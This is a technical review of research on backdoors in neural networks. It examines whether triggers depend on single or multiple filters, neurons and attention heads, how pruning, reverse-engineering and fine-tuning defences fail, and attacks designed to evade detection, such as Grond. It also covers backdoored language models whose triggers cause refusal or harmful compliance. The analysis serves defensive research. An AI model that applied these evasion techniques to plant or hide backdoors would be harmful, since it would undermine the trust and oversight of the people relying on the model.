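A backdoor that needs two shapes in the image may still depend on only one filter in some layers. For example, one filter may respond to a triangle and another to a square, while a third, in a later layer, becomes active only when both of the others are. Because the third filter's activation already indicates both shapes, an analyst who raises it on a clean image may get the target label without either shape.

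The number of parts in a trigger doesn't determine how many filters the backdoor uses. Even in the first layer, one filter could respond to both the yellow shape and the red one, at different positions in its feature map, because both colours are bright in an image's red channel. A trigger with only one part can require several filters, for instance one for its colour and another for its outline.

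The "and" could also arise at the output, from simple addition. Suppose the triangle adds $a$ points to the target label's lead over the correct class, and the square adds $b$. Let $L(x)$ be the correct class's lead on a clean picture $x$. Both shapes together must change the answer, but neither may do so alone:

$$a<L(x),\qquad b<L(x),\qquad a+b>L(x)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every picture, these conditions can hold for all pictures only if the largest lead is less than twice the smallest. For example, if the leads range from 2 to 10 points, at least one shape has to add more than 5 to overcome the lead of 10, and that shape alone would change the answer on the picture with a lead of 2. Classifiers are usually far more certain about some pictures than others, so simple addition is unlikely to produce a backdoor that works almost always with both shapes and almost never with one.

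Veldanda and colleagues describe their backdoor as inactive when only one of the two shapes appears. If that holds across most pictures, the network probably detects the combination before its final sum. A single filter in a later layer might do this and be enough to trigger the backdoor, or several filters might do it together, each too weak to change the answer alone.

ABS's patch search could have missed such a filter. A filter that computes the "and" may stay at zero until both shapes are nearly complete, and the search would then have no gradient to follow, as with DFBA. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) notes that the released ABS code flags a network only if a reconstructed trigger works on more than 88% of images. The scanner can therefore rank the right neuron first and still pass the network as clean.

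This explanation is more plausible because *Neural Cleanse*, which reconstructs a trigger without assuming that one neuron carries the backdoor, also failed on the same network. Even after Veldanda and Garg gave it the correct target label, ASR remained at 99.82%. They point out that the method looks for a small, contiguous pattern, whereas this trigger consists of two separate shapes. Difficulty in rebuilding the trigger would explain both failures, whether or not the network contains a sufficient filter.

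### A test with the true trigger

The researchers who planted the backdoor had the trigger, so they could settle the question by switching filters between their clean and triggered outputs. For one layer, the test would run as follows:

1. Apply the stimulation test to each filter, using its triggered output, to look for a sufficient one.
2. If there is none, switch a growing group of filters to their triggered outputs until the backdoor works.
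3. Return the members of this group to their clean outputs one at a time. Whenever the backdoor still works, leave that filter at its clean output, and otherwise restore its triggered output.
4. Search the rest of the layer for another group that can set off the backdoor.

If the backdoor works fully or not at all, the third step leaves a group in which every filter is needed as long as the filters outside the group have clean outputs. A group of two or more is therefore direct evidence of joint dependence. If the last step finds a separate group, the backdoor is also redundant. Repeating the test layer by layer would show where the backdoor changes from depending on several filters to depending on one, if it ever does.

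For the triangle-and-square trigger, the analyst should also record runs with only one shape. A filter that changes with the triangle alone probably detects part of the trigger, while one that changes only with both shapes may compute the "and".

In their test with the yellow patch, Wang and colleagues found a group of filters that could set off the backdoor, but they did not identify which filters in the group were responsible.

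### Many active neurons in face recognition

A similar gap appears in work on triggers that cover most of a face. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) built eight backdoored networks, each to recognize ten celebrities. Four used photo-app effects as triggers: an older face, a younger face, makeup or an artificial smile. The other four used real expressions: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes or a slightly open mouth. The app's effects changed 78% to 88% of the image. With the larger of two amounts of poisoned data, ASR ranged from 68% to 95% for the app's effects and from 60% to 90% for the expressions. The expression figures are rough because each came from ten test images.

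Sarkar and colleagues plotted neuron activations in the second-to-last layer and found several peaks for every trigger. They took this as proof that more than one neuron encodes each trigger, and concluded that ABS would fail. They could not run ABS on these networks because its released code worked only on CIFAR-10.

The peaks show that several neurons are active, but not what each contributes. Each might be able to trigger the backdoor alone, giving ABS several chances to find one. The backdoor might instead need all of them together. Or it might need only one, while the others respond to the same change in the face without affecting the output. In its original tests, ABS usually found several compromised neurons and still detected the backdoors, so having more than one doesn't predict that ABS will fail.

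Some of the peaks may not be specific to the backdoor. The second-to-last layer is close to the output, so a network that classifies a smiling stranger as the target person may activate many of the neurons it uses for that person's real photographs. This explanation fits another experiment by Sarkar and colleagues, who clustered activations from the same layer to separate triggered images from genuine ones. The clustering identified 60% of the triggered images for the open mouth and 68% for the artificial smile, but at most 10% for each of the other six triggers. It should have worked better if the peaks had belonged to neurons that only the trigger activates.

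Deleting neurons that the network also uses to recognise the target person would reduce clean accuracy, and deleting neurons that merely respond to a smile might leave the backdoor intact. The group test would show whether the neurons with peaks can set off the backdoor, and how many of them are needed.

Two limits of ABS are better reasons to doubt that it would detect these backdoors. Sarkar and colleagues note that its designers tested it on patches covering no more than 25% of the image, and that it relies on a trigger working on images of every class. The backdoors that used the app's effects worked on only one person's images. Both limits would apply even if each network had a single backdoor neuron.

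### Filters that also do ordinary work

*Fine-Pruning* prunes idle filters, so it can fail even when a backdoor doesn't depend on several filters together, if the backdoor uses a filter that ordinary images also activate. Veldanda and Garg varied training settings such as the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and training algorithm, and found that such changes can be enough to cause this. A face-recognition network with a sunglasses trigger had backdoor neurons that were idle on clean faces when it was trained with the settings from the original *Fine-Pruning* experiments. With other settings, the same task and trigger produced backdoor neurons that clean faces also activated, and the defence failed.

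This can happen even when the attacker knows nothing about the defence. Veldanda and colleagues also pruned, without fine-tuning, three networks whose triggers were sunglasses, lipstick and a Post-it note. When the pruned networks' clean accuracy was similar to that of networks repaired with the researchers' own method, ASR was still between 99.4% and 99.98%. By the time pruning had reduced ASR to zero, clean accuracy was at most 17.17%. These results are possible even if one filter carries the whole backdoor, as long as that filter is among the most active on clean images. They show that low activity on clean images is a poor guide to which filters to prune in these networks, but another per-filter score might still find the right filter.

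Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) ran into the same problem outside image recognition in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*. Their networks had five layers of 512 neurons, with no convolutional filters, and used summary statistics of internet connections to classify each connection as an attack or harmless. The trigger was a slight variation in a header value that normally stays constant within a connection, and it made the networks classify attacks as harmless.

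The researchers pruned the least active neurons in the first layer, in the last layer or throughout the network, but the backdoor survived each time. It also survived when they chose which neurons to prune by how often each was active instead of how strongly, and when they reversed the backdoor so that harmless connections looked like attacks. They then correlated each neuron's activity with the presence of the trigger. Many correlations lay between 0 and 1, and they concluded that most neurons served both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

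That conclusion is too strong to draw from the correlations. Consider a neuron that is silent on all clean connections and active on half of the triggered ones. If half of the sample carries the trigger, the correlation between the neuron's activity and the trigger's presence is only about 0.58, although the neuron responds to nothing else. A neuron that detects attacks in general can also correlate with the trigger, because every connection with the trigger is an attack, while many of those without it are harmless. Intermediate correlations can therefore occur with or without shared neurons, and they don't show how many neurons the backdoor needs.

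Fine-tuning also barely weakened the backdoor, and it took longer than training a new network. Among many combinations of pruning and fine-tuning, only pruning part of the first layer before fine-tuning visibly weakened the backdoor. Bachl and colleagues suggest that the first layer mattered because the trigger was so simple. Each neuron in that layer receives the altered statistics directly, so many could have carried the signal.

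Bachl and colleagues' experiments with decision trees separate shared use from joint action more clearly. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. They trained forests of 100 trees and pruned leaves that clean data rarely or never reached. In one dataset, only 7 of more than two million connections varied in the header value, and pruning reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero. In the other, 965 connections varied, and about 30% of the backdoor's success remained. They attribute the difference to these ordinary connections. A single leaf determines each tree's answer, so some overlap with ordinary data was apparently enough to protect part of the backdoor.

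The clean-label attack in *Temporal Poisoning* uses ordinary features even more directly. Its networks process recordings from cameras that register each change in brightness as a separate event and record when it occurred. The trigger changes only the timing of these events. Each pixel still registers the same number of them, so adding them all up gives the same picture. The network has to recognise a familiar picture with unusual timing, and it could plausibly do so with the neurons that normally process that picture.

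Pruning did little against this attack. The researchers pruned the last hidden layer in six combinations of dataset and network, and even the largest drop in ASR, 28 percentage points with a standard error of 27, may be due to chance. *Temporal Poisoning* argues that the trigger shares neurons with clean inputs because clean-label poisoning never changes the weights directly. But poisoning with false labels doesn't change them directly either, and pruning has removed many backdoors planted that way. A better reason to expect shared neurons is that the picture is unchanged.

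One comparison in the same experiments suggests that looking at neurons together can reveal signs of a backdoor that ranking them by activity misses. Spectral Signatures finds the main direction in which a whole layer's activations vary, and scores each training example by its position along that direction. On the convolutional network for handwritten digits, it found every poisoned example for the two triggers that worked best, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Pruning the same layer did not reduce ASR. The trigger had therefore left a clear trace in the layer, but not in neurons that were idle on clean data. That trace might come mostly from a few neurons. Spectral Signatures also did not separate the poisoned examples consistently in four of the six combinations.

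### Triggers that depend on the scene

Semantic triggers are ordinary parts of a scene, such as an accessory, a background object or a change of colour. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that defences that look for local or low-level anomalies often fail against these triggers. A network that already has to recognise cars can use its car detectors for the backdoor, so it may have no filters dedicated to the trigger.

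*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) tested another trigger that needs two parts in the input, an artificial pattern and a feature common in ordinary pictures. It targeted semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel in a picture. In one attack, the pattern makes the network label a car as road, but only if the car is red.

The defence ranked the channels of the final layer by their activity on clean images and switched off the least active. The table shows ASR for the attack on red cars and for a similar attack on cars of any colour.

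| Attack | Before pruning | 1% of channels removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on any car | 94.3% | 93.4% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Pattern on a red car | 92.0% | 91.8% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

Pruning lowered ASR by only about one percentage point in both attacks, so requiring a red car made almost no difference. *Poisoning the Pixels* suggests that the trigger's features may be spread over many positions and channels, which would let the backdoor survive the loss of some of them, but the experiment doesn't test this. In the original *Fine-Pruning* experiments, the defender had to remove more than two-thirds of the layer before ASR fell sharply, so a backdoor carried by a single channel could easily have survived the removal of the least active 10%.

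## Can an attacker spread a backdoor so that no filter stands out?

An attacker who expects a defender to rank filters can defeat the ranking in several ways, most of which don't spread the backdoor. The attacker can put the backdoor in a few filters that the ordinary task also needs, so that deleting them ruins the network, or leave the backdoor where it is and shrink the trace that the defender's score measures. The attacker can also spread the backdoor across so many filters that each contributes only a little. Pruning can fail in any of these cases, so a high attack success rate (ASR) after pruning doesn't show that the backdoor is spread out.

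### Sharing filters with the ordinary task

The *Fine-Pruning* paper also describes an attack designed to defeat pruning, which puts the backdoor in the same filters that the network uses for ordinary inputs. The remaining filters stay idle and serve as decoys. Liu and colleagues built such networks for recognizing faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Ordinary and triggered inputs activated only about 16% of the last convolutional layer in the face network, 15% in the speech network and 3% in the traffic-sign network.

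A defender who prunes the least active filters first removes decoys, then reaches filters used for both the normal task and the backdoor. In the face-recognition network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate (ASR) dropped. In the speech network, reducing ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. In the traffic-sign network, clean accuracy fell while ASR stayed high.

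This attack concentrates the backdoor in a small part of the layer instead of spreading it, and a single filter might be enough. Liu and colleagues suggest that the trigger could work by suppressing filters that clean images activate, or by activating filters more strongly than clean images do. Ranking filters by how inactive they are on clean images can't detect either effect, but the trigger-activated change (TAC) would detect both.

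They countered this attack by fine-tuning the network on clean data after pruning. Fine-tuning barely changes idle filters, but it does change filters that clean inputs activate, including those that also carry the backdoor. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the networks built to resist pruning.

| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
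| Face recognition | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The traffic-sign results fit this explanation, since fine-tuning alone had left ASR at 92.1% for the ordinary attack. The speech results are harder to explain, because fine-tuning alone worked slightly worse against shared filters than against the ordinary backdoor, where it had left ASR at 43.5%. Pruning before fine-tuning made a large difference, which is puzzling if pruning removed only decoys. Liu and colleagues also said they could not rule out an attacker supplying weights from which fine-tuning settles on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor.

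Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also kept the backdoor out of idle filters, but they edited the weights of trained networks directly. They changed only a few filters, typically one to three in the first layer, so their backdoors are concentrated too. After fine-pruning that lowered clean accuracy by 5%, the attack success rate was still at least 81%.

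That figure is less impressive when compared with the results for ordinary poisoned networks with the same triggers. On photographs of house numbers, the handcrafted backdoors had an ASR 9 and 27 percentage points higher for the two triggers tested. On CIFAR-10, their ASR was 5 to 17 points lower, because fine-pruning left the poisoned networks at 93% to 98%. Choosing the filters carefully therefore gave no advantage on CIFAR-10, where fine-pruning hardly worked against any of the backdoors.

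Hong and colleagues used active filters in the layers that the defender prunes. To protect the backdoor from fine-tuning, they instead kept the altered neurons near the output silent on clean data, so that fine-tuning would leave the weights behind them unchanged. ASR was at least 88% after fine-tuning alone.

### Shrinking the response that the defender measures

Ranking neurons by idleness is a weak method, so evading it is little evidence that an attack can evade better scores. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) considers a much stronger defender, who ranks neurons by how much their average activation changes when the trigger appears. *Neural Cleanse* ranks them the same way, but it uses a reconstructed trigger, while this defender has the real one.

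One attack trains the network to give much smaller outputs from the neurons that carry the backdoor, while still producing the same answers. In a traffic-sign network, the defender could remove the original backdoor while losing about 8% of clean accuracy. After the attack, the defender's ranking selected ordinary neurons for deletion first. Clean accuracy collapsed and the attack success rate rose, because the deletions removed signals that had competed with the backdoor.

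This is possible because larger weights after these neurons can make up for their smaller outputs. The backdoor can stay as concentrated as before, with only the neurons' ranking changed.

Tan and Shokri's more general attack trains the classifier against a second network, which learns to distinguish triggered images from clean ones by their activations in a hidden layer. The classifier learns to make the two sets of activations as hard to tell apart as possible. On CIFAR-10, pruning then removed the backdoor completely only once accuracy on clean images had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

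Triggered and clean images can't produce matching activations across all classes, because the later layers still have to assign triggered images to the target label and clean images to their own. The best way to hide the backdoor is for triggered images to produce activations like those of clean images from the target class. If the network learned to do this, the backdoor would share filters that the target class needs, and pruning them would damage the ordinary task. The backdoor could also have spread across more filters.

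As controls, Tan and Shokri trained four ordinary backdoored networks with a white square as the trigger. In two of them, the same pruning reduced clean accuracy below 40% before it removed the backdoor. They left these two networks out of their pruning tests. A ranking can therefore fail even when it uses the true trigger and nobody has tried to hide the backdoor.

### What the known attacks leave behind

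Xu and colleagues tested 12 known attacks against 17 defences. Four of the defences prune filters, five fine-tune the network, five inspect it for signs of a backdoor, two inspect its inputs and one intervenes during training. On CIFAR-10, each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one defence that prunes or fine-tunes.

To find out why, the researchers computed the TAC of the 512 filters in the last layer before the classification head. In backdoored networks, a few filters had far higher values than the rest. For ten of the attacks, they then switched off every filter above a chosen TAC threshold, and in each case some threshold made ASR low while keeping clean accuracy high.

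This experiment distinguishes between defences that fail because they rank filters poorly and those that fail because no ranking of filters could remove the backdoor. Seven of the 12 known attacks had an average ASR above 28% after the four practical pruning defences. Pruning by TAC defeated ten of the 12, which must include at least five of those seven. In these networks, pruning the right filters could defeat the attack, but the practical defences missed those filters or stopped pruning too early.

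In the same comparison, *Fine-Pruning* reduced the ASR of DFBA, which uses one filter per layer, to 0.03%. This contradicts the DFBA designers' report that the attack survived *Fine-Pruning*.

### Grond: suppressing the outliers during training

Xu and colleagues then designed an attack, Grond, to leave no such outliers. The attacker controls training and supplies the finished network. The trigger is a faint pattern calculated to push images towards the target class, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Throughout training, Grond weakens filters whose weights are unusually strong, as measured by the same bound that CLP uses to choose filters for pruning.

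The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. Narcissus, the known attack that best survived pruning, also leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weights, was the most effective defence overall.

| Defence | BadNets | Narcissus | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.6% | 98.0% |
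| *Fine-Pruning* | 71.7% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| ANP | 1.1% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| CLP | 49.0% | 97.8% | 87.9% |
| RNP | 13.8% | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| **Average of the four pruning defences** | 33.90% | 84.53% | 91.71% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.0% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.8% | 24.0% | 80.1% |
| **Average of all five fine-tuning defences** | 29.81% | 64.19% | 93.44% |

Clean accuracy after pruning averaged 92.4% for Grond, so the defences left the network usable with the backdoor intact. The gap between Grond and BadNets is very large, but BadNets is the oldest attack. Grond gains only 7 points over Narcissus against pruning and 29 against fine-tuning. Narcissus had the higher ASR after CLP, although only Grond's training uses CLP's score.

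Xu and colleagues report that without the correction that suppresses outliers, CLP or FT-SAM could defend a ResNet-18 against the same trigger. On InceptionNeXt, a newer design, the correction made almost no difference to pruning with CLP, which left ASR at 96.6% without it and 96.9% with it. The correction did matter for FT-SAM, which left ASR at 2.4% without it and 92.0% with it.

Keeping the correct labels matters too. When the researchers poisoned 5% of the data with false labels instead, FT-SAM reduced ASR from 100% to 0%, even though training still suppressed outliers. They attribute this to false labels blurring the link between ordinary image content and the true classes. But at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the false-label attack still had an ASR of 99.0% after FT-SAM, so this explanation is incomplete.

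The researchers also added the correction to known attacks and pruned the resulting networks with ANP. ASR rose clearly for BadNets and four others, but only slightly for WaNet and two other attacks that make small changes to the image. Xu and colleagues suspect that such slight triggers need prominent filters to have an effect. If so, some backdoors need outlier filters even when the attacker controls training.

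Grond also has weaknesses. On a DenseNet-121, FT-SAM reduced its ASR to 17% or 24%, depending on which network the attacker had used to calculate the trigger. But its ASR stayed above 93% after CLP on both German traffic signs and a 200-class set of photographs.

### Tests designed with Grond in mind

In two further tests, the defender knew how Grond works. The first was the pruning by true TAC mentioned earlier, which had removed ten known backdoors with little loss of accuracy but had no good threshold for Grond. In the second, the defender added random noise to the parameters that rescale each filter's output. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.3%, but ASR rose from 98.0% to 99.7%.

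Because the trigger is calculated to push images towards one class, it might fool even a network that was never poisoned, in which case there would be little backdoor to remove. In a third experiment, Xu and colleagues tested this with adversarial training, which trains a network to resist such calculated patterns. Accuracy under a standard attack of this kind rose from 3.8% to 62.2%, while the trigger's ASR fell only from 98.0% to 89.7%. The trigger therefore seems to rely on something the network learned from the poisoned data, beyond its general sensitivity to small changes.

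Later measurements support the finding that no filter stands out, but they make Grond look less powerful. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which two of Grond's designers co-wrote, compared ten attacks on four datasets. Grond generally had small values of both TAC and CLP's bound. Its ASR was 92.9% on CIFAR-10, but only 76.3%, 60.2% and 58.7% on the other three datasets. BadNets reached between 86.7% and 100% on the same four datasets with 0.3% of the training data poisoned, a smaller share than Grond used on any of them.

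Tajalli and colleagues warn that an attack may leave little trace because it failed to implant a strong backdoor. They also found that Grond left small traces inside the network, but its changes to the image were not small. Abad and colleagues, by contrast, describe Grond as stealthy in its trigger, activations and weights. They found that only 9 of the 183 defence papers they surveyed report any information on the stealth of the tested attacks, which means few defences have been tested against a range of backdoors whose stealth was measured.

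### Do flat scores mean that the filters act together?

Xu and colleagues conclude from the pruning test and the similar TAC values across filters that Grond spreads its backdoor over more filters. That is plausible, but the pruning result would also be explained if the backdoor used filters that the network needs for clean inputs. Grond's trigger contains features of the target class, so the filters that respond to it probably also help to recognise that class. Deleting them would lower clean accuracy even if only a handful caused the backdoor.

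The researchers could separate the two explanations by returning the filters with the highest TAC to their clean outputs one after another, as in the removal test, instead of deleting them. The backdoor would be concentrated in shared filters if ASR collapsed after a few were returned, and spread out if it took hundreds. Pruning curves ordered by TAC can't settle this, because deleting a filter also removes its normal function.

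The layer that Xu and colleagues examined also limits how its filters can act together. A ResNet-18 averages each of the 512 final feature maps and computes every class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Let $\Delta_i(x)$ be the change that the trigger causes in the average of map $i$, and $L_j(x)$ the lead of class $j$ over the target on the clean image. When only the filters in $S$ respond to the trigger, the network gives the target label if

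$$\sum_{i\in S}(w_{t,i}-w_{j,i})\,\Delta_i(x)>L_j(x)\quad\text{for every class } j\neq t$$

$v(S)$ is the share of images that meet this condition. Someone with the trigger could calculate $v(S)$ for any group of filters by running the network on each image twice, once clean and once triggered. A filter is sufficient for an image if its own term exceeds the lead of every other class.

In this layer, the filters' contributions to the class scores add up, as in the additive six-of-ten example. A backdoor could therefore need hundreds of these filters without any filter's contribution depending on the others. Such dependence would have to arise in an earlier layer, and an even profile in the final layer gives no evidence about whether it does.

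Similar TAC values across filters don't rule out a single filter that is enough to activate the backdoor either, because TAC leaves out the weights $w$. TAC also measures how much a feature map changes at each position, while the class scores depend only on the map's average. If the trigger moves activity from one corner of the map to another, TAC is high but the scores stay the same. A single dominant filter seems unlikely in a network trained to avoid outliers, but Xu and colleagues did not test for one, and they did not stimulate groups of filters to see how many the backdoor needs.

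### Backdoors hidden from inspection in other ways

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* notes that very fine or widely distributed changes can evade scans of a network's weights by leaving their overall statistics unchanged. In some attacks, the weights cancel the backdoor until the user removes some of them. Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Until Sparse*, exploited a standard method of speeding up networks, which deletes the two smallest of every four neighbouring weights. Average ASR rose from below 5% in the released network to above 95% after this step. ABS never listed the true target among its top three candidates, and applying CLP first didn't prevent the backdoor from appearing. Because this kind of pruning deletes individual weights, the result doesn't mean that deleting suspicious filters would activate such a backdoor.

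Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hide a backdoor as a faint signal under random noise in a network's weights. They prove that detecting it is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction with few non-zero entries in noisy data. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve that problem in the relevant range. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 93.5% and 99.6% for three network designs.

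The proof applies only when the defender has to distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one with similar noise added to its weights, not from the original. It also requires the original network to classify images confidently enough that this noise doesn't change its predictions. The attack alters only the fully connected layers near the output, so the proof doesn't cover backdoors in convolutional filters.

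*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that training would not naturally produce a network with added noise. Its own attack strengthens a direction the network already uses to tell two classes apart. The paper conjectures that a buyer who has no clean version of the network can't detect the change. After pruning, the attack success rate ranged from 44% to 100%. But the same triggers already worked on up to 96% of images in networks with no backdoor, so in some of these cases the backdoor had added little that pruning could remove.

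A defender can prune or retrain a network without knowing whether it has a backdoor, so even a complete proof that backdoors can be undetectable would not rule out removing them. Choudhary and colleagues recommend research on such methods. In their tests, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some networks but was not reliable enough to use alone.

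## Is the filter the right unit in which to look for a backdoor?

Almost every test so far has used the filter as its unit of analysis, but the next layer computes weighted sums of many filters' outputs. So a backdoor that looks spread out when filters are examined one by one can be a single change in one of those sums.

### A hundred filters and one direction

Suppose a layer has 100 filters, and their activations, each measured relative to its average on clean images, vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the trigger moves the layer's activations by 10 units along the direction that weights all filters equally. The squared weights of a direction add up to 1, so each weight is $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, and the trigger raises each filter's activation by $10\times 0.1=1$.

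A rise of one standard deviation is hard to see. Someone who looks at one filter and guesses that the trigger is present whenever the activation exceeds 0.5 will be right about 69% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The weighted sum of all the activations is far more informative:

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{100}0.1\,a_i,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1,\qquad \text{shift}=100\times 0.1\times 1=10$$

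The trigger moves this sum by 10 standard deviations. A cut-off at 5 would misclassify about three images in ten million.

An analyst who has the trigger can avoid the noise, because TAC compares each image with its own triggered copy. Here TAC is exactly 1 for every filter, which reveals the backdoor but doesn't rank the filters for pruning. If the layer had another 412 filters that did not respond to the trigger, TAC would separate them from the hundred filters that do, but no smaller group would stand out.

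Suppose the network gives the target label whenever $s$ exceeds 5. Restoring the clean outputs of 20 filters lowers the shift to 8, and the backdoor still works on 99.9% of images. Restoring 50 lowers the success rate to 50%. Subtracting the average of all 100 activations from each activation removes the shift, and every filter keeps 99% of its ordinary variance.

Joint dependence can disappear in the same way. If a backdoor needs filters α and β both to rise from 0 to 70, neither filter can trigger it alone. But moving 99 units along the diagonal between them raises both to 70 and triggers the backdoor. Finding a single direction that triggers a backdoor therefore doesn't show whether the filters' effects merely add up or the filters have to act together.

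Directions are also easy to find once the trigger is known. For any single image, the difference between its triggered and clean activations is a direction, so the claim that a backdoor has one means little unless the same direction works on images that the analyst didn't use to find it. A defender without the trigger has a harder search, because there are infinitely many possible directions and only 100 filters.

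### Where the triggered images lie

In 2022, Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence*, gave backdoors a geometric description that starts from the pixels. Imagine pictures with only three pixels, and a trigger that sets the third to a fixed value. Adding the trigger moves every picture onto the same plane. In general, if $m_i$ is 1 where the trigger overwrites a pixel and 0 elsewhere, and $t$ is the trigger's pattern, every triggered image satisfies

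$$m_i x_i=m_i t_i\quad\text{for every pixel } i$$

They call this set a hyperplane, although a hyperplane is defined by one linear equation and a patch of nine greyscale pixels imposes nine. They prove that if the attack always works and no other trigger does, the network has exactly one such region that leads to the target label.

The theorem follows almost directly from what a patch does to an image. It would hold whether the network recognised the patch with one filter or a hundred. It doesn't cover triggers that warp the image or change its colours.

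To link the region to neurons, Wang, Ding and colleagues looked at neurons' values before ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero. In a backdoored ResNet18, the trigger made the backdoor neurons' values positive, so ReLU left them unchanged and the layer behaved like a linear function. But they had planted this backdoor with a method that fixes in advance which neurons carry it, so the experiment can't show that ordinary poisoning would affect identifiable neurons in the same way.

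Their defence, NONE, still works neuron by neuron. During training, it identifies neurons with this kind of linearity, discards training images that give those neurons unusual values, and resets the neurons' weights. NONE made average ASR 54.83 times lower than it was without a defence for ordinary poisoning, but only 1.75 times lower for backdoors that arise naturally from clean data. Discarding poisoned images would weaken a backdoor wherever it sat in the network, so the larger figure is weak evidence that backdoors sit in individual neurons.

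*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), which introduced the method FeatureRE, applied the idea to activations instead of pixels. The *UNICORN* experiment described earlier, which held one part of a layer at its triggered values, later tested much the same idea. This approach fixes some activations and leaves the others free, so it suits a backdoor confined to part of the layer. In the hundred-filter example, that part would have to include most of the filters.

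### Attention heads in language models

Language models allow a more direct comparison between units and directions. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. MLP neurons, the closest counterpart of filters, process each token separately. With $h_i$ for the hidden state after layer $i$, $a_{ij}$ for the output of head $j$ and $m_i$ for the combined output of the layer's neurons,

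$$h_i=h_{i-1}+\sum_j a_{ij}+m_i$$

Because everything is added to the same state, a researcher can delete a head or subtract a direction from that state, regardless of which heads produced it. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did both in *Backdoor Attribution*. They planted three backdoors in each of two chat models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, which have about seven billion parameters each. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model label world news as sport, refuse ordinary requests, or comply with harmful ones.

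They ranked the heads with a stimulation test that gave each head a continuous score. On clean prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average output on triggered prompts and measured how much more probable this made the backdoor's response. They then deleted the top heads together. Separately, they summed the average triggered outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of all heads, and either added the resulting vector to the hidden state at one layer or subtracted it.

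| Model and backdoor | ASR with trigger | 8 heads deleted | 32 heads deleted | Vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong news label | 100% | 95.2% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong news label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
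| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

The vector's figures are for whichever layer gave the best result. Without the trigger or the vector, ASR was zero in every case.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues report that deleting about 3% of the heads cuts ASR by over 90%, and the abstract of the later conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the figure. That figure holds for two of the six backdoors. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5, ASR rose from 82.4% to 90.6% when the number of deleted heads increased from 16 to 32, so some of the additional heads may have been suppressing the backdoor.

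The researchers conclude that the heads have to work together. But if the backdoor needed all its heads, deleting any one of them would disable it, and deleting the top head lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 15 points. The results look more like redundancy, or like many small contributions that add up to more than the backdoor needs. In Llama-2's refusal backdoor, stimulating one head raised the probability of the backdoor's response by about 20% per token, yet the backdoor still worked on 98.4% of prompts after the researchers deleted the top 16 heads.

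Subtracting the vector lowered ASR more than deleting the 32 heads it was built from in five of the six cases. One possible reason is that other heads and neurons push the state in the same direction, and the subtraction cancels part of their effect too. Vectors built from random heads changed ASR by at most about 10 points, so an arbitrary vector of this kind isn't enough. In two cases, adding the vector to clean prompts produced a higher ASR than the trigger did, so the vector was sufficient by the earlier definition. In the other four, it was only partly sufficient.

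A low attack success rate (ASR) after subtraction doesn't mean that the model works normally again. If the test for the refusal backdoor checks only for the refusal wording the model learned, a model will pass as repaired even if it refuses in different wording or writes nonsense.

A single head can matter much more in other models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports an impact of about 94.6% from replacing one head's attention pattern with a uniform one, in critical layers where several backdoors shared parameters. The head could still pass on information but not select particular tokens. Yu, Zhou and colleagues used different models, backdoors and a different type of deletion, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither describes language models in general.

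Heads can also serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, as hybrid filters do. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output to another language. The heads that process the trigger overlapped with those that normally encode the output language, with a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one) between 0.18 and 0.43. If the two sets were the same size, they shared between 31% and 60% of their heads. Deleting the trigger heads would therefore probably affect the model's normal choice of language.

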